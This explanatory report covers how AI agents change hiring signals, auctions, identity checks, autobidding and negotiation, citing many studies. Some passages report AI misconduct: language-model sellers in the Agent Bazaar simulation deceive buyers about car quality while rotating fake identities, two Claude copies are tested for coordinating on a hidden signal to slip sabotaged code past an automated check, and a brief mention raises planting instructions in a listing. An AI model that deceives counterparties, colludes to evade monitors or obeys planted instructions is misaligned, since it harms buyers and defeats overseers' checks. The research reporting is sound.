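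The simulated market lost only about 1 percent of its total value, partly because workers no longer spent time on letters, and this saved effort, as in the clinic, offset some of the harm from worse selection. The 19 and 14 percent figures are for a complete loss of the signal, but real employers in 2024 still gave letters some weight. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages in the five months after the tool's launch, but both could stay the same even if employers hired different people.

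Evidence from other hiring settings also suggests that letters have become less informative. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most. The improvements didn't lead to more interviews, because they were mostly in standard passages that matter little to recruiters. Recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) described handling the growing number of AI-assisted applications with automated filters and "gut checks". Some had become suspicious of applications that matched the job description too closely, so tailoring could now count against an applicant.

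Cui and colleagues cite a LinkedIn report that job applications on its site rose by 45 percent in a year. An employer can leave most applications unread, but an office that has to answer every complaint, or a funder that promises to review every proposal, must read everything it receives. If their submissions doubled, as applications did on Freelancer.com, so would their work. In public consultations, officials may treat a large number of detailed letters as a sign that many people care strongly. The number of letters is much weaker evidence of this once an agent can write one for someone who hardly cares.

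### What could replace effort

An organiser who can no longer rely on effort has several alternatives, which favour different people.

| Replacement | Whom it favours | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | People who are willing and able to pay | None, since the fee stays the same |
| Refundable deposit | People who expect a reviewer to find their application genuine | Small, if reviewers can recognise worthless applications |
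| Cap on applications | Nobody in particular, but each person has to pick their best options | Small, if nobody can open extra accounts |
| Lottery | Nobody among those who enter | More entries and a smaller chance for each |
| Direct verification | People who really have the need or the ability | Small, if applicants can't use an agent during the check |

A fee of 31 would select the same people for the clinic as a form that took effort worth 31, and the clinic would receive the money, whereas the effort would be wasted. But the fee would exclude anyone who needed a place badly and had no money. A small fee is less harmful where the problem is volume. A charge of $1 per application would hardly affect someone applying for five jobs, but someone whose agent applied for 2,000 would pay $2,000. For this reason, Shahidi and colleagues expect social media sites to start charging for posts. They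 also note that Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already lets its customers charge agents for reading their pages.

The expected cost of a refundable deposit depends on the quality of the application. If the deposit is $50 and a serious applicant has a 95 percent chance of getting it back, applying costs $2.50 on average. Someone who sends worthless applications and gets the deposit back 10 percent of the time pays an average of $45 for each one. But somebody still has to read every application, and poor applicants may not have $50 to put down.

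Caps make people choose which jobs to apply for, so an application again shows real interest. Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* notes that cover letters used to signal interest as well as quality. Freelancer.com already had caps when it launched its AI tool, but a cap that people can raise for a few dollars works more like a low fee. Free members could apply for 6 jobs a month, while $4.99 bought 50 applications and $8.95 bought 100, along with access to the tool. The jobs that Cui and colleagues studied still attracted 51 applications on average.

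A lottery takes little effort and treats everyone equally, but it gets worse as more people with little need enter. If the clinic's second group had 400 people instead of 200, the net value under the lottery would be 3,900, well below the 5,000 that even the wasteful form achieved.

An organiser can directly verify what it wants to know, for example through a supervised work trial. Vaccari assumes that strong applicants need less effort than weak ones, and that this advantage is bigger in a trial than in writing letters, so a trial can separate applicants when letters no longer do. But employers can supervise only a limited number of trials. In Vaccari's model, requiring more trials can leave employers less well informed, because the AI company may respond by selling to weak applicants instead of strong ones.

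Checking an applicant's record is easier, but it favours people who already have one. Cui and colleagues warn that relying more on reputation may make it harder for newcomers to enter the market. On Freelancer.com, checking records would also be a poor way to choose workers if records are as weakly related to ability as Galdin and Silbert estimate.

Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, studied when employers should rely on the record instead. In their model, the answer depends more on how much applicants' tools differ than on how good the tools are. Suppose applicants' true quality runs from 0 to 100, and each can exaggerate it by some amount. If everybody can add 40 points, a required score of 100 admits exactly those whose quality is at least 60. If some can add 10 points and others 70, the same requirement admits a well-equipped applicant with a quality of 30 and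 rejects a poorly equipped one with a quality of 85. As these differences grow, the best rule gets closer to choosing by record alone.

Qian and Yu propose admitting applicants with strong records directly and letting some of the others try to qualify with a very demanding report. In the example, a required score of 150 would admit only applicants with a quality of at least 80 who could add 70 points. Few would qualify this way, but they would be good applicants whom the record alone would have missed. The model assumes that skill at exaggerating is unrelated to ability. If AI helps weak applicants most, as the cover-letter studies found, the demanding report would select less well.

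The proposal also spares most applicants the work of writing letters, but this may give employers little reason to adopt it, because they don't do that work themselves. In Qian and Yu's model, an employer who cares only about whom it hires can keep demanding reports that no longer affect the choice, and applicants can spend almost as much on them as the job is worth to them.

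## Many identities and shared models

A limit of five job applications per person works only if the platform can tell applicants apart. Most auctions, elections and matching systems assume that they can tell participants apart, and that participants mostly decide independently, so that they don't all make the same mistake. Agents make both assumptions less reliable, because one principal can run many agents under different names, and one language model can make decisions for thousands of principals.

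### Bidding under two names

Extra names do the most surprising damage in auctions that sell several items at once and accept bids on combinations. The standard strategy-proof rule for these is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, Edelman and Ostrovsky's benchmark for the Overture auctions. It gives the items to the bidders who value them most in total, judging by their bids, and calculates each winner's charge for the loss to the others as follows:

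payment of i = (others' best total value without i) − (others' total value in the actual result)

With a single item, the winner's presence costs the runner-up that item, so the winner pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose two plots of land, A and B, are useful only together. Nora values the pair at $10 and Omar values it at $8. If both bid honestly, Nora wins and pays $8. Now suppose Omar bids under two identities, offering $10 for A under one and $10 for B under the other. These bids total $20, so both win. Without the first identity, the other bidders could get at most $10 of declared value, whether Nora won the pair or the second identity won B. With the first identity present, they still get $10, because the second identity wins B. The first identity pays the difference, which is $0, and the second also pays $0 by the same calculation. Omar gets both plots for nothing, and the seller's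 revenue falls from $8 to zero.

The rule fails because it calculates the harm each identity does as if the other belonged to a stranger who would have bid anyway. If either identity dropped out, the others would be no better off, even though the two together take the land from Nora.

*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) calls these false-name bids, meaning bids that a participant submits under an extra identity. In the paper's example, a bidder who would have won honestly for 12 pays 10 by splitting the bid across identities, so only the seller loses. Omar's version is worse because the land goes to the wrong person.

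Omar doesn't need to bid as much as $10 per plot. If each identity bids b, between $5 and $10, each pays 10 − b, and Omar profits whenever b is above $6. But he risks a loss, because if a third bidder offers $9 for plot A alone, his first identity has to pay $9, which is more than the pair is worth to him. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) likewise gives one case in which false names help the bidder and one in which they hurt.

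### Auctions that extra names cannot beat

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction of this kind can always give the items to those who value them most and also make honest bidding under one name a dominant strategy. The proof is by contradiction and needs only two items and three situations.

1. One bidder wants A for $10, another wants B for $10, and a third wants the pair for $11. The first two must win. Each would still have won with a bid just over $1, so the auction can't charge either much more than $1, or they would bid less.
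2. A single bidder now values each item at $10 and the pair at $20, against the same $11 rival. This bidder could pose as the two winners in the first situation and pay about $2, so the auction can't charge more than that for an honest bid either.
3. Finally, a bidder values each item at $4 and the pair at $8. The $11 rival should win. But by claiming to value each item at $10, this bidder gets both for about $2. Lying pays, which contradicts the assumption.

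The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism is safe in some markets, for example when all the items are identical and each extra one is worth no more to a bidder than the last. But organisers often choose combination bids because the items, like Nora's plots, are worth more together.

For those cases, *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes several auctions that resist false names. The simplest sells everything as one lot in a second-price auction, where an extra bid can only raise the winner's price. Another, the Minimal Bundle mechanism, starts with the highest bid and gives that bidder only the items they need. It then goes down the list, skipping any bid that overlaps with items already sold. Winners pay the highest competing bid for any bundle that overlaps with theirs. Omar's two identities would each have to beat Nora's $10 bid and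 pay $10, so the pair would cost him $20.

These auctions also turn away honest bidders. If one real person wanted A for $9 and another wanted B for $9, both auctions would still sell the plots to Nora, who bid $10, although the other two valued them at $18 in total. The loss can grow with the number of items. Suppose one bidder offers $10 for ten items together, and ten others each offer $9.90 for a different one. Selling the items as a single lot produces a value of $10 out of a possible $99. *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms* (Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves that, under mild conditions, no deterministic auction that is immune to false names can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the possible value with m items, or about 18 percent with ten items.

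This guarantee covers the worst possible set of bids, and typical sales may lose far less. An organiser might reasonably keep the vulnerable rule and try to stop people from using two names.

Elections leave even less room for rules that withstand multiple identities. With two candidates, a majority vote is strategy-proof, but anyone who can vote repeatedly can decide the outcome. Conitzer and Yokoo report that the best rule immune to this elects a candidate if all votes agree and otherwise tosses a coin. Under this rule, a candidate supported by 100 voters and opposed by one would win half the time.

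A less drastic rule is possible if extra identities cost something. Suppose each candidate has a 50 percent chance of winning a tie, and each vote of lead adds one percentage point, so a 50-vote lead guarantees victory. Voters then gain nothing by casting an extra vote if the extra identity costs more than 1 percent of what victory is worth to them. If agents made identities a hundred times cheaper, each vote could add only a hundredth of a percentage point. A candidate would then need a lead of 5,000 votes to be sure of winning, so the result in a small committee would be close to a coin toss.

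### What an extra identity costs

Identities were easy to create before AI agents. Many websites have long required only an email address, and *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) notes that the cryptographic keys used as identities in decentralised systems cost nothing to generate. Keeping several identities active without revealing that they belonged to one person took effort. A person with nine shops has to write nine sets of listings, answer nine sets of customers and remember who said what. A language model can do all of this, so Shahidi and colleagues expect attacks with multiple identities, known as Sybil attacks, to become harder to detect.

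In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated such an operation in a used-car market with twelve buyers and twelve sellers, all run by language models. One dishonest principal controlled three, six or nine of the sellers. These sellers offered poor cars as good ones, each using a different writing style. When an identity's approval rating fell below 30 percent, the principal dropped it and opened a new one with a rating of 80 percent.

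With three false sellers, the dishonest principal took less than 5 percent of the market's revenue. With nine, it took 10 to 17 percent, depending on which model the buyers used. Those nine were three quarters of all sellers, so buyers avoided most of the bad cars. But they also bought less, making about six bids per round instead of ten. Some of this decline was inevitable because only three honest sellers were left. The buyers could have done better, since the honest sellers had nearly perfect ratings and the false ones averaged 40 to 50 percent.

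A platform could make replacement less attractive by starting newcomers at a rating below 80 percent. Honest newcomers would then have to work their way up from a bad reputation they had not earned.

### Checking who is behind the agents

Conitzer and Yokoo argue that demanding identity documents from everyone would put off most users. An organiser can remove the incentive to cheat by checking far fewer people. If 60 votes favour one option and 40 the other, the organiser needs to verify only 41 of the 60. Someone who cast several of the checked votes can answer for only one of them. The organiser deletes the others and counts again. In the land auction, the organiser would ask both winning identities for proof. Omar could answer for only one, which would then either lose or pay $10 for a plot that is useless to him by itself.

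Partial checks still require somebody to hand over documents. Puzzles meant to be solvable by people but not by programs require no documents, but they never stopped anyone from opening a few accounts by hand, and they protect less as programs get better at solving them. Another approach uses social networks, because false accounts can easily befriend each other but have trouble befriending real people. An agent that could befriend strangers by chatting pleasantly with them for months would weaken that defence too.

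A proof-of-personhood credential is meant to show that its holder is a real person with no second credential, without necessarily revealing who they are. World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, issues the best-known version after photographing a person's irises. In October 2026 it introduced a package for banks that includes verification of AI agents, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026). Users can delegate their proof to an agent, which a World executive compared to a power of attorney, as Xataka's *La empresa biométrica de Sam Altman hace su primer gran movimiento* reports. The agent service's first partners, listed in The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s biometric startup to help banks verify AI agents*, include investment firms but no banks.

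This is close to what an auctioneer needs, which is to see that the two bids come from one person. The auctioneer can do that without knowing Omar's name or stopping him from using ten agents. But credentials can be lent or sold. Omar would gain $8 from a second identity, so he would pay a neighbour up to that much to use theirs. The credential raises the price of a false name from almost nothing to whatever the neighbour charges. That may deter someone who needs a thousand names to win a ticket lottery, but not a bidder who needs one more for a valuable licence.

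A marketplace that required World's credential would also exclude nearly everyone. World claims to have verified over 18 million people, about 0.2 percent of the world's population.

The privacy risks are also serious, because people can't replace an iris as they would a stolen password. World says that its proofs preserve privacy, but regulators have not been satisfied. Xataka reports that Spain's data-protection authority stopped the company from processing data after more than 400,000 people there had registered. It also reports that Germany later asked the company to delete data and that other countries ordered it to stop operating in 2025. For a sale of second-hand furniture, an occasional false bidder probably does less harm than requiring iris scans.

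### Why shared errors don't cancel

Verifying that each voter is a different person doesn't make their decisions independent. Suppose 101 verified voters choose which of two repairs a building needs, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If they all follow the same answer from one model that is also right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time.

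Prices work in a similar way. Say that n agents each estimate the value of a house, with a typical error of σ, and that the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ. The typical error of their average is

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 100 agents each make an estimate that is off by about $10,000, their average is off by about $1,000 when the errors are independent. When the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average is off by about $5,500, which is no better than averaging three or four independent estimates, and adding more agents would barely reduce the error.

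Shared errors are not always worse than separate ones. Suppose all the bidders in the second-price auction for the painting, who valued it at $10, $8 and $5, used a model that bid 20 percent too low. The bids would be $8, $6.40 and $4. The $10 bidder would still win, but the seller would get $6.40 instead of $8. If only the $10 bidder's bid were too low, by slightly more than 20 percent, the $8 bidder would win instead. Shared errors can change the price without changing the order of the bids, so they are a bigger concern for the seller than for the bidders.

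Copies of a single model can make very similar errors. In the reserve-price experiment, where models' prices varied much less than people's, Feng and colleagues ran each set-up three times and found correlations above 0.99 between runs. Some of this correlation probably arose because the models reacted to the same changes in the number of bidders.

Agents built on different models can still make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With four options per question, models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. The study didn't test bidding, where errors may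 be more varied. In Shah and colleagues' sealed second-price auctions, for instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to overbid while GPT-4o and Gemini underbid.

### Many firms, one algorithm

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared model can lead to worse decisions overall even when it is more accurate than people. In their theoretical model, two firms take turns hiring from the same applicants, and each can use its own recruiters or a shared algorithm. Each firm can do better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two firms together can end up with worse hires than if both had kept their recruiters.

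In a small example, there are two strong applicants and one weak one, and each firm hires one person. Recruiters rank the weak applicant first 10 percent of the time, second 30 percent and last 60 percent. The algorithm never ranks the weak applicant first, but ranks that applicant second 34 percent of the time.

If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses first always hires a strong applicant. The second firm hires the next applicant on the same list, who is the weak one 34 percent of the time. If both use their own recruiters, the first firm hires the weak applicant 10 percent of the time. In the other 90 percent of cases, one strong and one weak applicant remain, and the second firm hires the weak one 25 percent of the time. That 25 percent is the 10 percent of cases in which its recruiters rank the weak applicant first, plus half of the 30 percent in which they rank the weak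 applicant second, because half the time the first firm has already hired their top choice. Overall, the weak applicant gets a job 32.5 percent of the time when both firms use recruiters, compared with 34 percent when both use the better algorithm.

Neither firm has a reason to go back to recruiters. If the order of choice is random and the other firm uses the algorithm, a firm hires the weak applicant 17 percent of the time with the algorithm and 17.5 percent with recruiters. Recruiters are less accurate, but they add a second opinion to the market, and part of the benefit goes to the other firm. An algorithm would still be worth sharing if it were much better, which in this example means ranking the weak applicant second less than 32.5 percent of the time.

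### When copies of one model act alike

*Agent Bazaar* also put five copies of the same model in charge of competing shops for 365 simulated days. Each customer compared three shops and bought from the cheapest. When the models had no instruction to keep prices up, 87 percent of the shops run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, as did 67 percent of those run by GPT 5.4 and none of those run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each percentage is based on only 15 shops. Karten and colleagues never mixed the models, so we don't know whether five different ones would have avoided the price war.

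When customers could compare all five shops, more than 65 percent of the shops failed, whichever model ran them, even when every agent was told to keep its prices above cost. One likely reason is that a shop charging slightly more than the others sells nothing. Each shop started with 500 in cash and paid fixed costs of 2 a day, so it could last at most 250 days without a sale.

The five Claude shops settled at prices of about 1.94 times cost, which kept them all in business at their customers' expense. Each shop could see competitors' earlier prices and respond to them, as could the pricing programs that learned to coordinate over time, so the result doesn't show whether copies can coordinate usefully without communication. Testing that would require keeping the copies from seeing anything the others did.

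If two people lost each other at a railway station, it would help if their agents were copies of the same model, because both agents would probably suggest the same meeting point. But if the two agents had to choose between two equally good clinics with one free appointment each, both would apply to the same clinic, and only one could get the appointment. If each agent tossed its own coin to choose, they would pick different clinics half the time. An organiser could do better by giving each agent a different number and a rule for using it to choose a clinic.

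In 2025, Olli Järviniemi tested whether two copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet could choose the same hidden signal without communicating. A matching signal would let a sabotaged program past an automated check. The copies occasionally succeeded, even with signals that were not obvious, but they usually chose different ones.

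## Reporting preferences to one's own agent

An agent in a real auction depends on its principal to tell it what the item is worth, and the principal may be unsure or may lie. Delegation therefore adds a stage in which the principal instructs the agent before the agent bids, ranks or bargains.

A strategy-proof rule makes it best for an agent to report honestly to the auction or matching system. If the agent enters a single second-price auction and bids exactly the value its principal gave it, the principal also does best by being honest with the agent, because instructing it amounts to bidding directly. But many agents adjust to one another over thousands of rounds, or pursue a goal other than their principal's profit. In those cases, a principal can gain by lying to their own agent.

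### Two shops and two learning agents

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, describe the first stage as a game between the principals. Principal i has true preferences sᵢ but may declare something else. The agents then play T rounds, each following the preferences declared to it, and the principal's payoff is

Uᵢ = (1/T) · Σ uᵢ(sᵢ, aₜ)

where aₜ is the combination of actions that all the agents took in round t. The declarations determine the actions, but the true preferences determine what the actions are worth. Honest instructions are an equilibrium if no principal can raise Uᵢ by lying while the others are honest.

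The companion paper, *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), applies this to repeated auctions. The agents keep regret low, meaning that in the long run no single fixed bid would have done noticeably better. A typical agent gives every possible bid a weight and picks bids at random in proportion to their weights. After each auction, it raises the weight of every bid that would have made a profit. It never bids more than the value its principal declared.

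Suppose two shops repeatedly compete for the same advertising slot in second-price auctions. The slot is worth 40 cents to the first shop and 50 cents to the second. If both are honest with their agents, the second shop wins almost every time and the first earns nothing. Now suppose the first shop tells its agent that the slot is worth $1.

1. At the start, both agents bid at random, one anywhere up to $1 and the other anywhere up to 50 cents.
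2. Bids above 50 cents always win for the first agent, so it soon makes no others.
3. The second agent can't go above 50 cents, so from then on it loses whatever it bids. Every bid earns nothing, the weights stop changing, and it keeps bidding more or less at random below 50 cents. It leans slightly towards higher bids, because those won a few of the early auctions.
4. The winner pays the loser's bid, which averages about 27 cents.

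The first shop gains about 13 cents per auction by lying, and the slot goes to the shop that values it less. The second agent could have made the lie expensive by always bidding 50 cents, its dominant strategy. But that agent's regret is already close to zero, because no bid it could make would win.

In a first-price auction, the same lie loses money. The first agent pays its own bid when it wins, so it lowers its bid when its rival bids low. The second agent can then win by bidding a little more, and its weights shift towards higher bids until both agents bid close to 50 cents. The first shop would pay about 50 cents for a slot worth 40. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that if the bids of two such agents settle into a stable pattern, the shop with the higher declared value wins and pays roughly the lower declared value. The shops therefore pay roughly what they would in a second-price auction,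 so each does best by declaring its true value.

Banchio and Skrzypacz found the reverse with Q-learning programs, which kept bids low in first-price auctions and high in second-price ones. Two differences probably explain this. First, Kolumbus and Nisan's agents learn what every bid would have earned, and the Q-learning programs also bid competitively in first-price auctions when given that information. Second, Kolumbus and Nisan's shops place different values on what is being sold, so in second-price auctions one agent loses constantly and stops learning, whereas the Q-learning programs had equal values. An organiser can't tell which format rewards lying without knowing how the agents learn.

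Kolumbus and Nisan acknowledge that the auctioneer should lose less when there are many advertisers whose values vary. But the loss could also be larger if the agents can pay each other outside the auction. In that case, according to *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024), revenue from a second-price auction could fall to zero.

When a first-price auction sells two ad places instead of one, advertisers can gain by misreporting their values to their own agents. Kolumbus and Nisan studied a case where two advertisers both valued a click at 1 and the top place got twice as many clicks as the other. In equilibrium, one advertiser tells its agent the highest value it can and the other claims 0.54. The auctioneer then gets 11 percent of the value of the clicks, compared with 31 percent if both are honest, and the advertisers keep the rest. Each would prefer to be the one who exaggerates,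 but if both exaggerate, both lose money.

Lying to one's own agent can also hurt everybody who does it. In an example from Kolumbus and Nisan, scaled up to whole numbers, two factories make the same product for $60 a unit, and the price is $120 minus the total number of units. If both owners report their costs honestly, each agent makes 20 units, the price is $80 and each factory earns $400. If one owner claims a cost of $45, their agent raises output to 30 units and the rival's agent cuts back to 15. The price falls to $75, but the lying owner earns $450. When both owners choose their best lie, they both claim a cost of $48 and each earn only $288. The price falls to $72, which benefits their customers.

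The false cost commits the agent to a high output, and the rival's agent adapts to it. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that a principal with a dominant strategy can also gain by misreporting, whenever it would gain by committing to some other action first and letting the other side respond. Misreporting can help because it changes how the others behave, while a dominant strategy is only guaranteed to be best when their behaviour is fixed.

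### Advertisers who ask for a return

Advertisers on large platforms often don't give their agents a value per click. *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) gives a typical instruction, which is to get as many clicks as possible while spending at most $1,000 a day, $2 per click on average and $10 on any one click. A modern autobidder turns such goals into a separate bid for every search, whereas Overture's aimed for a position on the page.

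In their survey, Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, state one widely studied version of the problem as

maximise Σ xⱼvⱼ subject to Σ xⱼvⱼ ≥ τ · Σ pⱼ

Here xⱼ is 1 if the advertiser wins auction j and 0 if not, vⱼ is the value of winning, pⱼ is the payment, and τ is the required return on each dollar spent. Payments matter only through the constraint, so saving a dollar helps the autobidder meet its objective only if that dollar pays for another click. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why advertisers accept this objective. Firms usually fix a budget and then try to reach as many people as they can, they struggle to put a dollar value on a click, and they can easily check afterwards whether the autobidder met its target.

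Suppose a hotel and an airline both ask for at least a dollar of value per dollar spent (τ = 1). A click on the first search is worth $10 to the hotel and nothing to the airline. A click on the second is worth $1 to the hotel and $10 to the airline. In second-price auctions with honest bids, the hotel gets the first click for nothing and the airline gets the second for $1.

The hotel's autobidder can better meet its instructions by bidding 11 times the value of each click, which is $110 for the first and $11 for the second. It wins both, paying nothing for the first and $10 for the second, so it gets $11 of value for $10. The airline's autobidder can't outbid it for the second click, because it would have to pay $11 for a click worth $10 to the airline.

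The usual argument for honest bidding is that, in each auction taken separately, a bidder does best to win whenever the price is below its value. A bidder with a target for its average return cannot treat auctions separately, because a bargain in one leaves room to overpay in another. Aggarwal and colleagues show that in strategy-proof auctions, such a bidder does best to bid the same multiple of its value everywhere, and that this multiple is usually above 1.

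The two clicks in the example produce $11 of value out of a possible $20. If the second click were worth one cent to the hotel instead of $1, they would produce barely half. *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (2022) cites a 2019 proof that second-price auctions between such bidders achieve at least half of the best possible total in equilibrium. The total counts what the advertisers' budgets and targets would allow them to pay. The proof assumes that no bidder plays a strategy that another strategy always matches or beats, and without that assumption there is no guarantee. Profit-maximising bidders in the same auctions would achieve the full total.

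Autobidders may never reach an equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that autobidders' bids can move chaotically, so that a tiny difference at the start leads to completely different bids later. This can happen with only two autobidders and two items if the adjustments after each round are large enough. The guarantee of one half still holds for some common adjustment rules, so an advertiser may be unable to predict its own results even when the market as a whole does tolerably well.

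Advertisers can also gain by misreporting their limits. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) gives an example with four searches, each sold in a second-price auction. The first advertiser has a budget of $20 and the second has $49, and each wants as much value as its budget can buy.

| | Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 | Search 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
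| Value to the first advertiser | $2.10 | $40 | $30 | $20 |
| Value to the second advertiser | $1 | $20 | $25 | $100 |

If both advertisers report their true budgets, the first's autobidder may settle on bidding 70 percent of value and the second's on 91 percent. The first advertiser then wins searches 1 and 2, worth $42.10 to it, for $19.11. If the first advertiser instead claims to have only $10, its autobidder ends up bidding full value while the other bids about 22 percent of value. The first advertiser then wins searches 1, 2 and 3, worth $72.10 to it, for $10.

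The lie works because it rules out the worse result. If the first advertiser reports its true budget of $20, the autobidders could settle on either division of the searches. If it reports $10, the division that gives it searches 1 and 2 can't last. It could afford them only if both autobidders bid very low, and at those prices the second advertiser could afford to take search 2 as well.

Alimohammadi and colleagues proved that neither first-price nor second-price auctions are safe from such lies in general. First-price auctions are safe if every autobidder must bid the same multiple of value in every auction, but an advertiser might get around this restriction by splitting its campaign in two. Advertisers also have less reason to lie when they compete hard for all the same searches.

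*Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) uses a weaker standard, comparing the worst result of honesty with the worst result of lying, and the best with the best. For advertisers with a target cost per sale, second-price auctions pass both tests if autobidders may vary their multiple from search to search. This would reassure an advertiser who always expects the worst or always expects the best, but not one who can tell which equilibrium is likely.

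### Choosing an agent as a move in a game

A principal also chooses which agent to use, and the best choice may depend on the other side's agent. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz treat this choice as a game. In their first example, two firms send agents to negotiate a contract. Each firm picks either a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second firm can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Strong models increase the gains from the deal, and the tool shifts bargaining power to the second firm. The table gives three of the eight possible results.

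| Models and tool | First firm's payoff | Second firm's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cheap, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Both strong, without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Both cheap, without the tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Whatever the other firm does, the first firm does better with a cheap model, and the second does best with a cheap model and the tool. So they end up in the top row, although both would prefer the middle row.

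Madmon and Tennenholtz propose a mediator as a remedy, such as the platform that hosts the negotiation, to change the choice of agents rather than the rules of bargaining. If the platform bans the tool, both firms still choose cheap models and the total rises to 8.47. The first firm gains, but the second ends up slightly worse off than before the ban.

A mediator can sometimes get the result it wants by promising a payment it never has to make. Suppose two firms' agents can negotiate in ordinary language or in a fixed format, and the mediator is the platform they use. If both use ordinary language, the firms earn 5 and 3; if both use the fixed format, they earn 3 and 5; and if the formats differ, each loses 2. The platform promises a bonus of 8 to any firm that chooses ordinary language when the other doesn't. Ordinary language is then the better choice for each firm whatever the other does,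 so both choose it and neither collects the bonus.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also tested mediation using records of bargaining between 13 language models. Without a mediator, one side used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in equilibrium. Restricting both sides to Google's Gemini models, excluding one older model, raised the total payoff by about 11 percent. If that older model had been allowed, the restriction could have led to a worse result than no mediation. Recommending pairs of models and giving vouchers to principals who followed the advice raised the total by about 30 percent, and the vouchers cost about 10 percent of the original total.

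These models are all old now, so the particular pairings are of little use. A platform would also need new bargaining data whenever a company released a new model. A platform that sells one company's models also has an incentive to restrict customers to them, whether or not the customers benefit.

### Sixty-nine employees and a broken bicycle

Most research on bargaining agents uses imaginary goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used snowboards, books, a bag of ping-pong balls and other things that belonged to the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of them for less than ten minutes each about what they would sell and might buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled on the office messaging system without consulting the employees again. They made 186 deals worth just over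 $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people, and only one of the runs counted. In that run and one other, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People with Opus made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less than buyers with Haiku. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One owner's broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

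Owners didn't seem to notice when they got a worse deal. They rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, even though the survey showed them their results from all four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. That split could easily be chance, but 28 people are also too few to rule out a moderate preference for the stronger agent. The fairness ratings are better evidence that people don't recognise a poor deal, perhaps because $38 for a broken bicycle looks reasonable to someone who hasn't seen an offer of $65.

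Some employees asked for a friendly negotiator and others for a tough one, but this made little measurable difference. People who asked for aggressive bargaining sold their items for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic took the asking prices into account, the effect of the aggressive style on sale prices was no longer statistically significant, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less. The numbers that owners gave their agents may have mattered more than the tone they requested, which would fit Kolumbus and Nisan's theory. The experiment can't confirm this, because the sellers who asked for more may have owned better things. Anthropic also notes that a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra found that people's prompts did affect how well their agents performed.

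The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so they had little reason to deceive another person's agent, for instance by planting instructions in a listing. The company was also testing its own products.

### When agents want the wrong things

One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had inferred his taste very accurately, but not that he had no use for a second board. A mistake like this costs one person money, but if many agents make similar mistakes, people who don't use agents can lose too.

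Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that, because of how developers train today's agents, nobody can be sure what the agents are optimising. Economists usually read a market price as a sign of how much people want something. When agents do the buying, the price depends on the agents' choices, and any systematic gap between those choices and people's preferences can distort the price.

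Suppose 100 people each want one of 50 identical bicycles, and the most each would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $100. The price that sells every bicycle is about $50. If agents buy for half of these people, and every agent overestimates what a bicycle is worth to its principal by $20, the price rises to about $60. People who buy for themselves then pay $10 more or go without, while some principals pay $60 for a bicycle worth just over $40 to them. The higher price may also lead manufacturers to make more bicycles.

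If half of the agents instead overestimated by $20 and the other half underestimated by $20, the price would stay at about $50, although some bicycles would still go to the wrong people. Errors distort the price when they tend to be in the same direction, which is more likely if the agents all run on the same model.

### Saying more than people have patience for

Agents could also help markets reflect people's preferences more closely, because most mechanisms collect much less than people know about what they want. An auction of ten bus routes that accepts bids on combinations has 1,023 possible combinations, and one with 20 routes has more than a million. Bidders won't value that many, so they bid on a few and the auctioneer never learns how much they value the rest.

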